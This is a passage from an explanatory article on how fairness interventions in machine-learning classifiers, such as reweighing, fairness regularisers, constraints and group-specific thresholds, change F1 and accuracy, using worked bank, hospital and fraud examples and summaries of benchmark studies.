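| Group B, defaulters | 100 | 0.75 | 75 |
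| Group B, repayers | 400 | 1.06 | 425 |

In the weighted data, both groups have a default rate of 15%. A model trained on these data overestimates the risk in group A and underestimates it in group B. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a well-specified logistic regression that includes group membership and has plenty of data, the log-odds of each person's prediction, ln(p/(1 − p)), shift by the log-odds of the overall base rate minus the log-odds of the group's base rate.

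For the bank, this is equivalent to keeping the same probabilities and moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.39 in group A and 0.59 in group B. The people it adds in group A have default probabilities between 0.39 and 0.50. Adding them lowers accuracy but raises F1 because their probabilities are above 0.344. The people it removes in group B have probabilities between 0.50 and 0.59, and removing them lowers both measures. Accuracy must therefore fall, but F1 could rise or fall.

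Ionescu and colleagues tested reweighing on 3,000 simulated data sets of 10,000 people. In one condition, a minority made up 20% of people and had a base rate of 13.5%, against 10% for everyone else. Reweighing shrank the recall gap between the groups from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three-quarters of that came from levelling down, as the minority's recall fell from 69% to 63%, adding 82 missed cases per 10,000 minority members.

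Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. Based on the published averages, F1 works out to about 0.66 both before and after reweighing, because reweighing replaced about 31 minority members on the list with about 34 other people, and roughly half of each set were positives. Neither measure showed that more of the missed cases were now minority members.

When the groups had equal base rates, reweighing changed each group's recall by at most 0.1 points. Equal base rates make all the weights close to 1, so reweighing cannot close a recall gap caused by something other than unequal base rates. Reweighing can also create a gap. In the minority condition, a decision tree's recall gap rose from almost zero to 4.3 points after reweighing.

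*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) reports experiments with combinations of fairness interventions. It attributes at least part of the loss in accuracy and F1 to the interventions giving more positive outcomes to the unprivileged group and more negative ones to the privileged group.

### Regularised losses

With a fairness regulariser, training minimises a combined loss:

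total loss = prediction loss + λ × gap.

For each batch of training records, the program computes the prediction loss and the gap, then adjusts the model to lower their weighted sum. If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A larger λ puts more weight on reducing the gap, even when that makes predictions worse.

When the probabilities are known and the two groups are the same size, the best cut-offs under a demographic parity penalty are 1/2 + λ for the group with the higher selection rate and 1/2 − λ for the other. As λ rises, decisions change first for people whose probabilities are close to 1/2, so accuracy falls slowly at first and then faster.

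Removing positive predictions in the group with the higher rate always lowers F1, since the people affected are all more likely than not to be positives. Adding positive predictions in the other group raises F1 until the cut-off there drops below F1/2, which happens at λ = 0.15 for a classifier with an F1 of 0.70. F1 can therefore rise under a light penalty and fall under a heavy one, provided the additions outnumber the removals at first.

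In practice, selection rates are hard to optimise because they jump whenever somebody crosses the cut-off, so a common penalty uses the difference between the groups' average scores instead. In the higher-scoring group, lowering one person's score from 0.95 to 0.85 reduces that penalty as much as lowering another's from 0.55 to 0.45, but with a cut-off of 0.5 only the second change affects a decision. The penalty can also change the order of people within a group, and then the people whose decisions change are no longer the borderline ones.

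Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several penalties in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*. On the Adult dataset, with men and women as the groups, the penalty on average scores cut the demographic parity gap from 16.5 points to 1.3 and accuracy from 85.6% to 82.4%. It also more than doubled the equal opportunity gap, which had been 8.4 points. When a model flags the same share of two groups with different base rates, it tends to catch a larger share of the positives in the group with the lower base rate.

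Liu and colleagues also varied the weight on their penalty, which compares the groups' full score distributions. Accuracy was highest at the smallest weight they plotted, 0.0001. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the parity gap from 6.7 to 2.8 points. Raising it further to 0.1 widened the gap, so a larger weight does not guarantee a smaller gap once the optimisation becomes difficult.

### Constraints and multipliers

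With a regulariser, the developer chooses λ and measures the resulting gap after training. A constraint instead lets the developer set the largest acceptable gap, and the training procedure finds the λ that achieves it. λ is then called a Lagrange multiplier.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, minimised the ordinary training loss while keeping a measure of unfairness between −c and c. They measured unfairness as the covariance between group membership and a person's distance from the decision boundary, which is easier to optimise than the selection rates. Tightening c brings the selection rates closer together but may reduce accuracy more. They note that the same problem can be written as a regularised loss, with the Lagrange multipliers as the weights.

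*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) treats the search as a game between two players, one choosing a classifier and the other choosing the multipliers. In outline:

1. The program trains a classifier with the current multipliers.
2. It measures how far the classifier violates each constraint.
3. It raises the multipliers on the violated constraints. For demographic parity, this makes it more expensive to flag people from the group with the higher selection rate and cheaper to flag people from the other group.
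4. It trains again with these costs attached to each record, and repeats.

The average over the rounds converges to the solution. This average is a randomised classifier that mixes the classifiers from different rounds, so it may flag a person on one occasion and not on another. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends the approach to problems with more than two classes, again by turning each step into training that penalises some errors more than others.

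A fairness constraint limits the gap in selection rates between groups but does not determine whose predictions change to close it. On the Adult data set, Zafar and colleagues' constrained classifiers moved men out of the high-income class and women into it. On a data set for predicting which bank customers would subscribe to a term deposit, the same method closed the gap between age groups only by removing people from the predicted subscribers, because that reduced accuracy less. The researchers note that a bank may prefer gaining new subscribers to losing existing ones. They also tested a version that prevented members of the group with the higher selection rate from losing a positive prediction. It gave more people in both groups positive predictions, and it was less accurate at the same ratio of selection rates.

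*When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) measured how many decisions different methods changed after tuning them to similar accuracy and fairness. On Adult, the game-based method changed 18.9% of decisions in an average run, but only 0.06% of people had their decision changed in all ten runs. The randomised classifier probably explains much of this gap. More than 37% of its changes did not help to equalise selection rates. Group thresholds changed 8.6% of decisions on average, and 8.5% of people had their decision changed in every run.

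### Group thresholds

Group thresholds still select the highest-scoring people in each group, and the people added or removed are those closest to the old cut-off. If the scores rank people well, this gives the best marginal precision available.

Goethals and colleagues show when separate cut-offs for each group are enough to correct biased scores. Suppose men and women with the same education are equally likely to merit a high income, but biased data make women's scores 10% lower at every level of education. The order within each group is still correct, so a cut-off of 0.50 for men and 0.45 for women restores the fair decisions. If the bias also changes the order within a group, for example because the data understate only some women's prospects, no pair of cut-offs can fully correct it.

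One version of equalized-odds post-processing sets how many decisions to reverse in each group, then picks the people at random. In the bank example, raising group A's recall from 60% to 80% means catching 10 more of its defaulters. Only 20 of the 450 unflagged people in group A will default, so flagging people at random has a marginal precision of 4.4%. If 40% of the borrowers just below the cut-off will default, flagging those borrowers instead has a marginal precision of 40%.

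| How the bank finds 10 more defaulters in group A | People added | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.900 | 0.688 |
| Lower cut-off for group A | 25 | 0.895 | 0.696 |
| Random choice among the unflagged | 225 | 0.695 | 0.440 |

Both changes make recall equal across the groups, but one raises F1 slightly and the other lowers it by more than a third.

*Fairness Theatre* gives a real example of poor selection. One of its methods closed the recall gap between male and female students only by raising false positive rates. The share of unsuccessful female students predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 84%. Students wrongly marked as on track get no extra help.

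Setting separate thresholds for each group can also reduce the number of people predicted positive. In Goethals and colleagues' test on the Adult dataset, thresholds set for demographic parity cut the share predicted to have a high income from 24.7% to 16.7%. Accuracy fell by only 1.3 percentage points, but the figures imply that F1 dropped from about 0.60 to 0.49. More than half of the net reduction in positive predictions was among people who did have high incomes, so both accuracy and F1 had to fall.

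The same method can lengthen the list of positive predictions in one version and shorten it in another. Reject option classification changes the decisions that the model is least certain about. With default settings, it predicted a high income for 39.3% of people in Adult in Goethals and colleagues' study. Krco and colleagues' tuned version did so for about 9% of each gender. About 24% of people in the data have high incomes, so the tuned version's F1 could not exceed 0.55 even if every positive prediction were correct.

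### An F1 gain at a 40% base rate

Suppose a hospital predicts which patients need follow-up. Groups A and B have 10,000 patients each, and 40% of each group need follow-up. The model's recall is 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B, and its false positive rates are 0.10 and 0.05. Reweighing would do almost nothing because the base rates are equal, so the hospital instead lowers the cut-off for group B until recall is 0.80 there too. This raises group B's false positive rate to 0.20.

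| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after | Both before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 3,200 | 2,400 | 3,200 | 5,600 | 6,400 |
| False positives | 600 | 300 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,800 |
| False negatives | 800 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Accuracy | 0.860 | 0.810 | 0.800 | 0.835 | 0.830 |
| F1 | 0.821 | 0.716 | 0.762 | 0.772 | 0.790 |

The hospital has flagged 1,700 more patients, 800 of whom need follow-up, so marginal precision is 0.47. F1 rises because this is above 0.386, half of the original F1, and accuracy falls because it is below 0.5. With a 2% base rate, the same changes in recall and false positive rate would lower both F1 and accuracy, because only 2.6% of the newly flagged patients would need follow-up.

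The change satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because the gap in false positive rates has doubled from 5 to 10 points. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how the benefit of 800 more patients receiving the care they need compares with the burden of 900 unnecessary follow-ups, which cannot be determined from either measure.

F1 rose because the original cut-off had left out 1,700 patients in group B who had a 47% chance of needing follow-up, and flagging them would have raised F1 whatever the hospital's reason. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012) proved in *Optimizing F-Measures* that no classifier using the same records can have a higher F1 than the best single cut-off on the true probabilities. The best cut-off on any other score that ranks people in the same order does equally well. If an intervention raises F1 without using new information, the original model must have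 had a poor cut-off for F1 or a poor ranking.

The hospital can check this by choosing the cut-off that maximizes F1 without any fairness requirement. Suppose this cut-off flags the same 1,700 patients in group B and 500 more in group A, 45% of whom need follow-up. F1 is then 0.793, accuracy is 0.828, and recall is 0.86 in group A and 0.80 in group B. Equal recall lowers F1 by 0.003 compared with this model, but raises it by 0.018 compared with the original model.

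An intervention can also improve the ranking, for example by using group membership when the original model did not. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) helps to detect this because it does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. The pre-processing method that lowered F1 on Adult from about 0.60 to 0.58 improved the ranking slightly, raising AUC from 0.843 to 0.850, but at the default cut-off it flagged too few people for F1 to benefit.

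## What happened to F1 when many fairness methods were compared?

Fairness interventions can raise or lower F1, and large comparisons show what standard methods tend to do. Chen and colleagues compared 17 methods in 2022 and followed with a 2023 study of people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once. Both studies used small tabular datasets that fairness researchers had reused for years, so their results mainly show how older methods behave on familiar benchmarks.

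### How often performance fell

In the first study, a task was a data set paired with a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not put anyone at a disadvantage. The eight tasks came from five data sets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a Portuguese bank's records of who subscribed to a term deposit, and a US survey of medical care. The researchers trained seven kinds of model for each task (logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four neural networks) and applied each method to each model. One method could run on only six tasks, which left 938 combinations of method, model and task. The researchers ran each combination 50 times.

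Performance fell significantly in 53% of applications of the fairness methods, averaged across the 11 performance measures. The figure ranged from 42% to 66% by measure and was highest for accuracy, so F1 on either class fell no more often than accuracy did. The other 47% includes both real gains and changes too small to distinguish from chance.

"Significantly" refers to a test that compares 50 runs with the method against 50 runs without it, and with that many runs even a small difference can be significant. The researchers also compared the size of each fall with the normal variation between runs. On average, the fall was "large", meaning at least 0.8 standard deviations, in 42% of applications. On Adult, where each test set has about 13,600 people, an accuracy near 85% varies by roughly 0.3 points between random test sets, so a loss of a quarter of a point can count as large. On German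 credit, with 300 people in each test set, a large loss is about 2 points. The percentages therefore show how often a method caused a detectable loss, but not how many points were lost.

Worse performance did not always come with better fairness. On average across four fairness measures, the methods significantly narrowed the gap between groups in only 46% of applications. In 25% of cases, fairness and performance both got worse.

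The harm also varied widely by method. Reweighing did the least, with a significant fall in 27% of its combinations of task, model and measure. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its leaving features and labels unchanged. Another likely reason is that it mostly changes borderline decisions. Learning fair representations, which replaces each person's features with new ones that hide group membership, did the most harm, with a large fall in 89% of combinations, but it also narrowed gaps more often than any other method, in 71%. Even the method that most often gave the best balance of fairness and performance did so in only 30% of combinations.

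### Accuracy as a guide to F1

The researchers also checked whether a change in accuracy predicts changes in the other measures. They calculated rank correlations across all 938 applications, then within each of the 56 combinations of task and model. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the applications in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Changes compared | Rank correlation, all applications | Combinations (of 56) with the same significant pattern |
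|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and F1 on the favourable class | 0.41 | 27 |
| Accuracy and F1 on the unfavourable class | 0.53 | 29 |
| Accuracy and macro-F1 | 0.67 | 37 |
| F1 on the favourable class and F1 on the unfavourable class | −0.16 | 16 |
| Macro-F1 and MCC | 0.96 | 56 |

Accuracy and F1 on the favourable class reliably moved together in fewer than half of the combinations, so readers can't reliably infer the effect on F1 from a paper that reports only accuracy. Macro-F1 and MCC nearly always moved together.

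The negative correlation between the two classes' F1 scores follows from the marginal-precision rule. Suppose a model has an F1 of 0.60 on the favourable class and 0.90 on the unfavourable class, and an intervention gives more people the favourable prediction. F1 on the favourable class rises if more than 30% of these people (half of 0.60) truly belong to it. F1 on the unfavourable class rises only if fewer than 45% (half of 0.90) belong to the unfavourable class, so more than 55% must belong to the favourable one. If the share who belong to the favourable class is between 30% and 55%, F1 rises on that class and falls on the other. Accuracy rises when the share is above 50%, so in this range it can move in the same direction as either F1.

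The choice of measure also changes which method looks best. Among the 17 methods, a version of reject option classification that aims at equal opportunity had an average rank of 2 on macro-recall (the unweighted average of the two classes' recall) but 11 on accuracy.

### One protected attribute or two

A person can be disadvantaged by both sex and race, and a method that addresses one attribute may neglect the other. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested 11 methods on five data sets with two attributes each. They trained four kinds of model and repeated every experiment 20 times. Two attributes give four subgroups, such as non-white women, and the gap is the largest difference between any two subgroups. F1 in this study is macro-F1.

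On average, F1 fell by 0.8% when the methods handled one protected attribute and by 1.7% when they handled two. Accuracy fell by 2.1% and 2.4%, respectively. These are relative changes, so a 1.7% fall takes an F1 of 0.700 to about 0.688. The average F1 changes are small partly because some methods raised F1 and others lowered it.

| Method | What it changes | Accuracy, two attributes | F1, one attribute | F1, two attributes | Selection-rate gap, two attributes (points) |
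|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | weights of training records | −0.2% | −0.3% | +0.2% | −3.0 |
| Disparate impact remover | feature values | −0.9% | −2.0% | −3.6% | −2.6 |
| Meta fair classifier | training objective | −9.4% | +0.3% | −1.4% | +19.2 |
| Adversarial debiasing | training, against a model that guesses the group | 0.0% | +1.3% | +0.3% | −0.4 |
| Prejudice remover | training loss, through a fairness regulariser | −1.6% | −3.4% | −10.4% | −5.6 |
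| Equalized odds post-processing | some final decisions | −1.6% | −2.8% | −2.1% | −3.8 |
| Calibrated equalized odds | some final decisions | −0.6% | −4.6% | −2.2% | −0.6 |
| Reject option classification | decisions near the cut-off | −6.1% | +1.3% | +1.7% | +10.4 |
| Fair-SMOTE | adds artificial training records | −5.4% | +1.8% | +1.5% | −0.4 |
| MAAT | combines models trained for performance and for fairness | −0.4% | −1.0% | −2.9% | −4.1 |
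| FairMask | protected attributes in the test records | −0.4% | +0.2% | −0.2% | −3.4 |

The prejudice remover shows how a small loss of accuracy can accompany a large loss of F1. With two attributes, it raised macro-precision by 4.3% and cut macro-recall by 8.5%, which suggests that it predicted the rarer class less often. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people, 170 of whom are positives, and flags 140, of whom 90 are positives. Its accuracy is 0.87 and its macro-F1 is 0.75. If a regulariser then unflags 70 of those people, including 40 positives, accuracy falls only to 0.86, but F1 on the positives falls from 0.58 to 0.42 and macro-F1 falls by 11% to 0.67.

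Reject option classification and Fair-SMOTE each lowered accuracy by 5% to 7% but raised F1 by 1% to 2%, with higher macro-recall and lower macro-precision. Fair-SMOTE adds artificial records until every combination of group and outcome is equally common in the training data. In theory, a well-fitted model trained on this data gives a positive prediction to anyone whose true probability of a positive outcome is above their group's base rate, instead of above 50%. If the base rate is 17%, people with probabilities between 17% and 50% also get positive predictions. These extra positive predictions all lower accuracy, but those for people with probabilities above half the current F1 raise F1 on the positive class.

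The gains in F1 came with little improvement in fairness on the measure in the last column. Reject option classification widened the largest selection-rate gap by 10.4 points and narrowed gaps in only 6.7% of the combinations of data set, model and fairness measure. Fair-SMOTE left the selection-rate gap almost unchanged but cut the recall gap by 3.8 points. Reweighing was the study's clearest case of better fairness without a loss of F1. It narrowed the selection-rate gap by 3.0 points and the recall gap by 4.0 points, while F1 rose by 0.2%. FairMask came close, with a 0.2% loss of F1.

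Chen and colleagues emphasise that handling a second attribute doubles the effect on F1 but hardly changes the effect on accuracy. The doubling depends heavily on one method, the prejudice remover. For the other ten methods, the average F1 loss rises from about 0.6% to 0.9%, and two of them, equalized odds post-processing and calibrated equalized odds, lose less F1 with two attributes than with one.

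When the methods targeted only one attribute, fairness on the other attribute got worse in 57.5% of combinations on average. F1 does not measure this effect.

### Imbalanced data and precision

In both studies, the methods gave worse trade-offs on data sets where one class was much more common than the other. In the first study, the best results came from COMPAS, where the majority class makes up 54.5% of records, and the worst from the Portuguese bank data, where it makes up 87.3%. In the second study, the three strongest methods (reweighing, MAAT and FairMask) also did best on COMPAS out of the five data sets. They preserved precision less well than the other performance measures.

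Chen and colleagues suggest that balanced data are easier to classify, which leaves methods more room to preserve performance. Neither study tested this, and it fits COMPAS poorly. In Chai and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training was far less accurate on COMPAS than on Adult. COMPAS is also the only nearly balanced data set in either study, so any other unusual feature of its records could have produced the same pattern. The way the studies judged trade-offs may also contribute, because their baseline replaces randomly chosen predictions with the majority class, which lowers accuracy only slightly when that class covers 87% of people.

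### Tests on health records

*FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) tested 12 fairness methods with six kinds of model on seven health data sets, on conditions including stroke, sepsis and Alzheimer's disease. The fairest methods of each type were optimised pre-processing (which edits features and labels), the prejudice remover, and equalized odds post-processing. With these three, accuracy and F1 both fell by about 0.1 on average. This is a much larger loss than the averages in the 2023 study, but the two are not directly comparable because the 2023 averages cover all 11 methods, not just the fairest.

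In the worst cases, F1 and accuracy again fell by different amounts. Optimised pre-processing lowered F1 by up to 0.6 and accuracy by up to 0.2. Equalized odds post-processing lowered F1 by up to 0.3 and accuracy by up to 0.7.

One of the largest drops in F1 was on records of 1,245 heart-attack patients, about 100 of whom died. The fairness intervention, optimised pre-processing, reduced the number of deaths the model correctly predicted from about 96 to about 36.

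| Heart-attack records | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.946 |
| Precision | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| Recall | 0.959 | 0.358 |
| F1 | 0.963 | 0.519 |

The model satisfied nine of the study's 11 fairness criteria after the change, up from between four and six. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would see a loss of less than five points, but a model that predicted survival for everybody would have an accuracy of about 0.92. Some of the loss in performance came from missing information, because the researchers gave this method only the five attributes most closely correlated with the outcome, in yes-or-no form. An F1 of 0.96 for predicting deaths is surprisingly high, and may mean that some of the original inputs nearly recorded the outcome itself.

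FAIR-CARE also ranks learning fair representations first among pre-processing methods for accuracy and F1, although it did the most damage in Chen and colleagues' first study. The two findings probably do not conflict, because the FAIR-CARE researchers changed the data after the method first performed very badly on the health data. They reduced the data to a balanced subset of about 1,000 records, kept only the most relevant attributes and tuned the method's main parameter. Balancing alone can raise F1. A classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.84 when half the patients are positives, but 0.43 when 5% are. The ranking therefore does not compare the methods under the same conditions.

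Criscuolo and colleagues also report results on 73,450 hospital records of patients with diabetes, 57% of them positives. Without any intervention, most of the models satisfied nearly all the fairness criteria, and they take this as evidence that a model can perform well without being less fair. But the best F1 was 0.47 and the best accuracy 0.62, while flagging every patient would have given an F1 of about 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.57. Models that can barely tell patients apart have little opportunity to treat groups differently, so this result is little evidence about whether a useful model would also have been fair.

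Some of the health data sets are very small. The sepsis data has 878 patients, about 35 of whom died. If the researchers split these patients into five test sets, each would contain about seven deaths, and missing one more death would lower recall by about 14 percentage points.

*Intersectional Fairness in Healthcare AI* (Kennedy, Farayola and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample of 376,357 members of an Irish healthcare organisation. The model predicted which members would report being dissatisfied, and the study compared results across ten subgroups defined by race, gender and age. They combined a method that edits the data, the game-based training procedure described earlier, and equalized odds post-processing. The game-based procedure kept 93% of the original F1 on average, and combining it with the data edits kept 94%.

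These losses look small partly because the original F1 was only about 0.27. The published figures imply that roughly 11% of members were dissatisfied, so flagging everyone as dissatisfied would give an F1 of about 0.20. A model that keeps 93% of its F1 drops from 0.27 to 0.25 and loses roughly a quarter of its advantage over flagging everyone.

F1 and accuracy also changed differently within individual subgroups. Under the game-based procedure, the ratio of selection rates between Asian men aged 65 or over and white men of the same age rose from 0.33 to 0.99. F1 for the Asian men fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, but accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.66. Post-processing alone raised accuracy for Black men aged 65 or over from 0.74 to 0.82 but lowered their F1 from 0.26 to 0.20. When Kennedy and colleagues also edited the data, this group's F1 fell to 0.16.

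### How much the familiar benchmarks can show

Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 90% of fairness papers use no more than three data sets. Their own two studies used five each, but both included Adult, COMPAS and the US medical survey, and the second counted two consecutive years of that survey as separate data sets. The studies are therefore not independent evidence, and any agreement between them may partly reflect shared records. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers often choose data sets arbitrarily and process them inconsistently, which makes results hard to generalise or reproduce. It introduces FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular data sets with software for processing them in the same way. Researchers could use it to test how far the findings about F1 depend on the usual benchmarks.

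Recent work on the old benchmarks still often describes performance without F1. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) trained a small neural network on Adult, COMPAS, German credit and the medical survey with increasing weights λ on a fairness regulariser. Accuracy generally fell as fairness improved, and fell further when a fairness measure started further from its target. On the medical survey, accuracy rose slightly at low λ before it fell.

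The COMPAS results may be unreliable. The network's accuracy before any fairness penalty was 96.6%, while other studies report about 66% to 68% on these data, so the inputs may have included information about the outcome.

Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a model on the medical survey. About 83% of people in the survey are not heavy users of medical care, so a model that flags nobody would be less than four points below the network's starting accuracy of 86.6%, but its F1 would be zero. In their case studies, Rahman and colleagues chose the fairest settings that kept accuracy within five points of the starting model. That rule would have allowed the model that flags nobody. One of the three models they chose for the medical survey was 82.3% accurate, slightly less than the model that flags nobody.

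Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used newer data from 20,000 applications to a Southern European digital lender, with a default rate of 15.2%. A neural network ranked applicants better than a logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734, but it treated the groups more unequally. The *disparate-impact ratio*, the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the other group's, was 0.58 for the network and 0.67 for the regression. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points, and Alcarva concludes that the trade-off is weaker than people assume.

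That conclusion applies only to how well applicants are ranked, because AUC measures only ranking. F1 also depends on the cut-off, so a small loss of AUC can accompany a large change in F1 in either direction. With 15.2% of applicants defaulting, F1 is 0.26 if the lender flags everybody and 0 if it flags nobody.

### Language models as classifiers

Some organisations now turn each person's record into text and ask a language model to classify it. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares this approach with traditional machine learning on six tasks aimed at reducing bias in predictions from tables. The traditional methods' F1 was 9.3% higher on average, and their accuracy was 11.1% higher. They were also fairer, with selection-rate gaps 48.3% smaller and recall gaps 59.6% smaller.

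The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers then repeated the comparison on Adult with stronger language models, and traditional methods still had an F1 about 6% higher, whether the protected attribute was sex or race. Traditional methods also still had smaller gaps between groups. Comparing the 9.3% and 6% figures doesn't measure how much the stronger models narrowed the F1 gap, because the 9.3% is an average over all six tasks and the 6% covers Adult alone. The results cover only language models available by April 2026.

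On these tasks, traditional methods did better than language models on both F1 and fairness, so an organisation that switched to them could have improved both. The comparison is between two kinds of system, so it does not measure how much F1 a given language model loses when a developer makes it fairer.

Post-processing is a natural way to make a closed language model fairer because it needs the model's outputs but not its internal weights. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) applies it to language models that classify records from Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome, as well as short biographies and online comments. The researchers write each table record as a list, replace coded column names with plain descriptions, and leave out sex and race. The marginal-precision rule applies to these systems too, since it does not depend on the type of model.

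## Why does the cost differ between rare and common outcomes?

In the large benchmark comparisons, fairness methods gave worse trade-offs on data where one class was much more common than the other, but those data sets differed in too many other ways to show why. Part of the explanation is arithmetic, since a small rise in the false positive rate can sharply lower precision when positives are rare, while accuracy barely changes. However, a model of a rare outcome may flag almost nobody at the usual cut-off of 0.5, and an intervention that makes it flag more people can then raise F1.

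### Precision when positives are few

In the earlier hospital example, with a base rate of 40%, F1 rose when the hospital lowered the cut-off for group B. That group's recall went from 60% to 80% and its false positive rate from 5% to 20%.

Suppose only 2% of patients need follow-up and all recall and false positive rates stay the same. Each group of 10,000 now has 200 patients who need follow-up. The same change catches 40 more of them but also flags 1,470 more people who don't need it. F1 falls from 0.260 to 0.175, and accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.85. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

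| Base rate in both groups | Positives among the newly flagged | F1 before | F1 after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 47% | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.835 | 0.830 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.880 | 0.840 |
| 10% | 13% | 0.589 | 0.508 | 0.903 | 0.845 |
| 2% | 2.6% | 0.260 | 0.175 | 0.921 | 0.849 |

F1 stays the same at a base rate of about 31%. Below that, it falls because the share of positives among the newly flagged is less than half the original F1. At a 2% base rate, the hospital could add at most 267 false alarms for its 40 extra true positives without lowering F1, which is a rise of 2.7 percentage points in group B's false positive rate. At a 40% base rate, that rate could rise by 21 points.

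Measures built only from recall and the false positive rate do not change with the base rate, so they cannot show this loss. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the true negative rate, rises from 0.813 to 0.825 in every row of the table. AUC does not depend on the base rate either.

In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) trained models on real emergency department records to predict whether patients at two Boston hospitals would be admitted. One of their methods lowers the worst false negative rate among groups defined by race, ethnicity and gender together. At the children's hospital, where 16.3% of visits ended in admission, this method reduced average precision from 0.67 to 0.64, while AUC stayed within 0.01 of the original. The average false negative rate across the groups improved only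 from 10.8% to 10.2%.

At the other hospital, 29.5% of visits ended in admission, and the false negative rate improved more, from 14.2% to 12.5%. Lett and colleagues report no comparable fall in average precision there. This fits the arithmetic, but that hospital also had seven times as many visits and treated adults, so rarity is only one possible explanation. The children's hospital lost precision only at strict cut-offs that catch fewer than half of admissions. With a cut-off that caught more than half, it would notice almost no difference.

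Chouldechova's formula implies that two groups with different base rates differ in precision even when a model has the same recall and false positive rate in both. For this reason, *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* adjusts average precision to a common prevalence before comparing a hospital alarm system's performance for men and women.

### What accuracy hides

Demographic parity lowered the perfect predictor's accuracy by 10 points when the groups had base rates of 50% and 30%. Suppose the base rates are 5% and 3% instead, with 1,000 people in each group. The predictor flags exactly the 80 positives. To reach parity at a selection rate of 5%, it must also flag 20 negatives in the second group. Accuracy falls by only 1 point, to 0.99, but F1 falls to 160/180, or 0.889, the same as with base rates of 50% and 30%.

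The two measures depend on different things here. When the selection rate equals the higher base rate and the groups are the same size, accuracy falls by half the difference between the base rates. F1 depends only on their ratio. If r is the lower base rate divided by the higher one,

F1 = 2(1 + r) / (3 + r).

With base rates of 1% and 0.2%, parity costs 0.4 points of accuracy and brings F1 down to 0.75.

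How serious that is depends on whom it affects. In both versions of the example, two in five of the people flagged in the second group are not positives, so an investigator wastes the same share of follow-ups. But only 2% of that group's non-positives are wrongly flagged when the outcome is rare, compared with 29% when it is common. Accuracy better reflects the effect on people who might be wrongly flagged, and F1 the effect on the investigator.

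A fixed tolerance also constrains very little when outcomes are rare. The perfect predictor, which flags 5% of one group and 3% of the other, already satisfies a rule that selection rates must be within 5 percentage points of each other, even though it flags the second group at only 0.6 times the rate of the first.

### Where the cut-off starts

A person's odds of being positive equal the population's odds multiplied by how many times as common that person's kind of record is among positives as among negatives. With a 40% base rate, a record must be 1.5 times as common among positives for the probability to reach 0.5. With a 2% base rate it must be 49 times as common, and with a 1.1% base rate about 90 times. Few records are that distinctive, so a model can rank people well and still flag hardly anyone.

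Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each contain 200 positives. With a cut-off of 0.5, a model flags 20 positives and 10 others in group A, and 8 positives and 4 others in group B, so recall is 10% in group A and 4% in group B. To equalise recall, the developer lowers group B's cut-off until the model flags 20 positives and 40 others there. F1 rises from 0.127 to 0.163 because a quarter of the 48 newly flagged people are positives, and F1 rises whenever that share is more than half the original F1, which here is about 6%. Accuracy falls from 0.981 to 0.980.

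As in the hospital example, the gain comes from an original cut-off that was badly placed for F1.

Real models behave this way. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 150,000 consumer credit records, 6.7% of them from borrowers who became seriously delinquent. A standard support vector machine missed all of these borrowers. The researchers had to count a missed delinquency as four times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a cut-off of 0.2, before the model was worth adjusting for fairness. Even then, it caught only 36% of the delinquent borrowers.

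*Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder case. Its main data set has a million bank records, 1.1% of which are fraudulent. Customers aged 50 or over make up 4.3% of the records and have a fraud rate of 3.5%, against 1.0% for younger customers. The researchers searched jointly for the best cut-off and the best way to rebalance the training data by age and outcome. They then tested the models on 100,000 records with the natural fraud rate. The last two columns give the flagging rate for older customers divided by the rate for younger ones, so 1 means parity.

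| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flagging ratio before | Flagging ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 53 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 46 | 0.58 |
| Support vector machine | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.97 | undefined | 0.55 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 16 | 0.55 |

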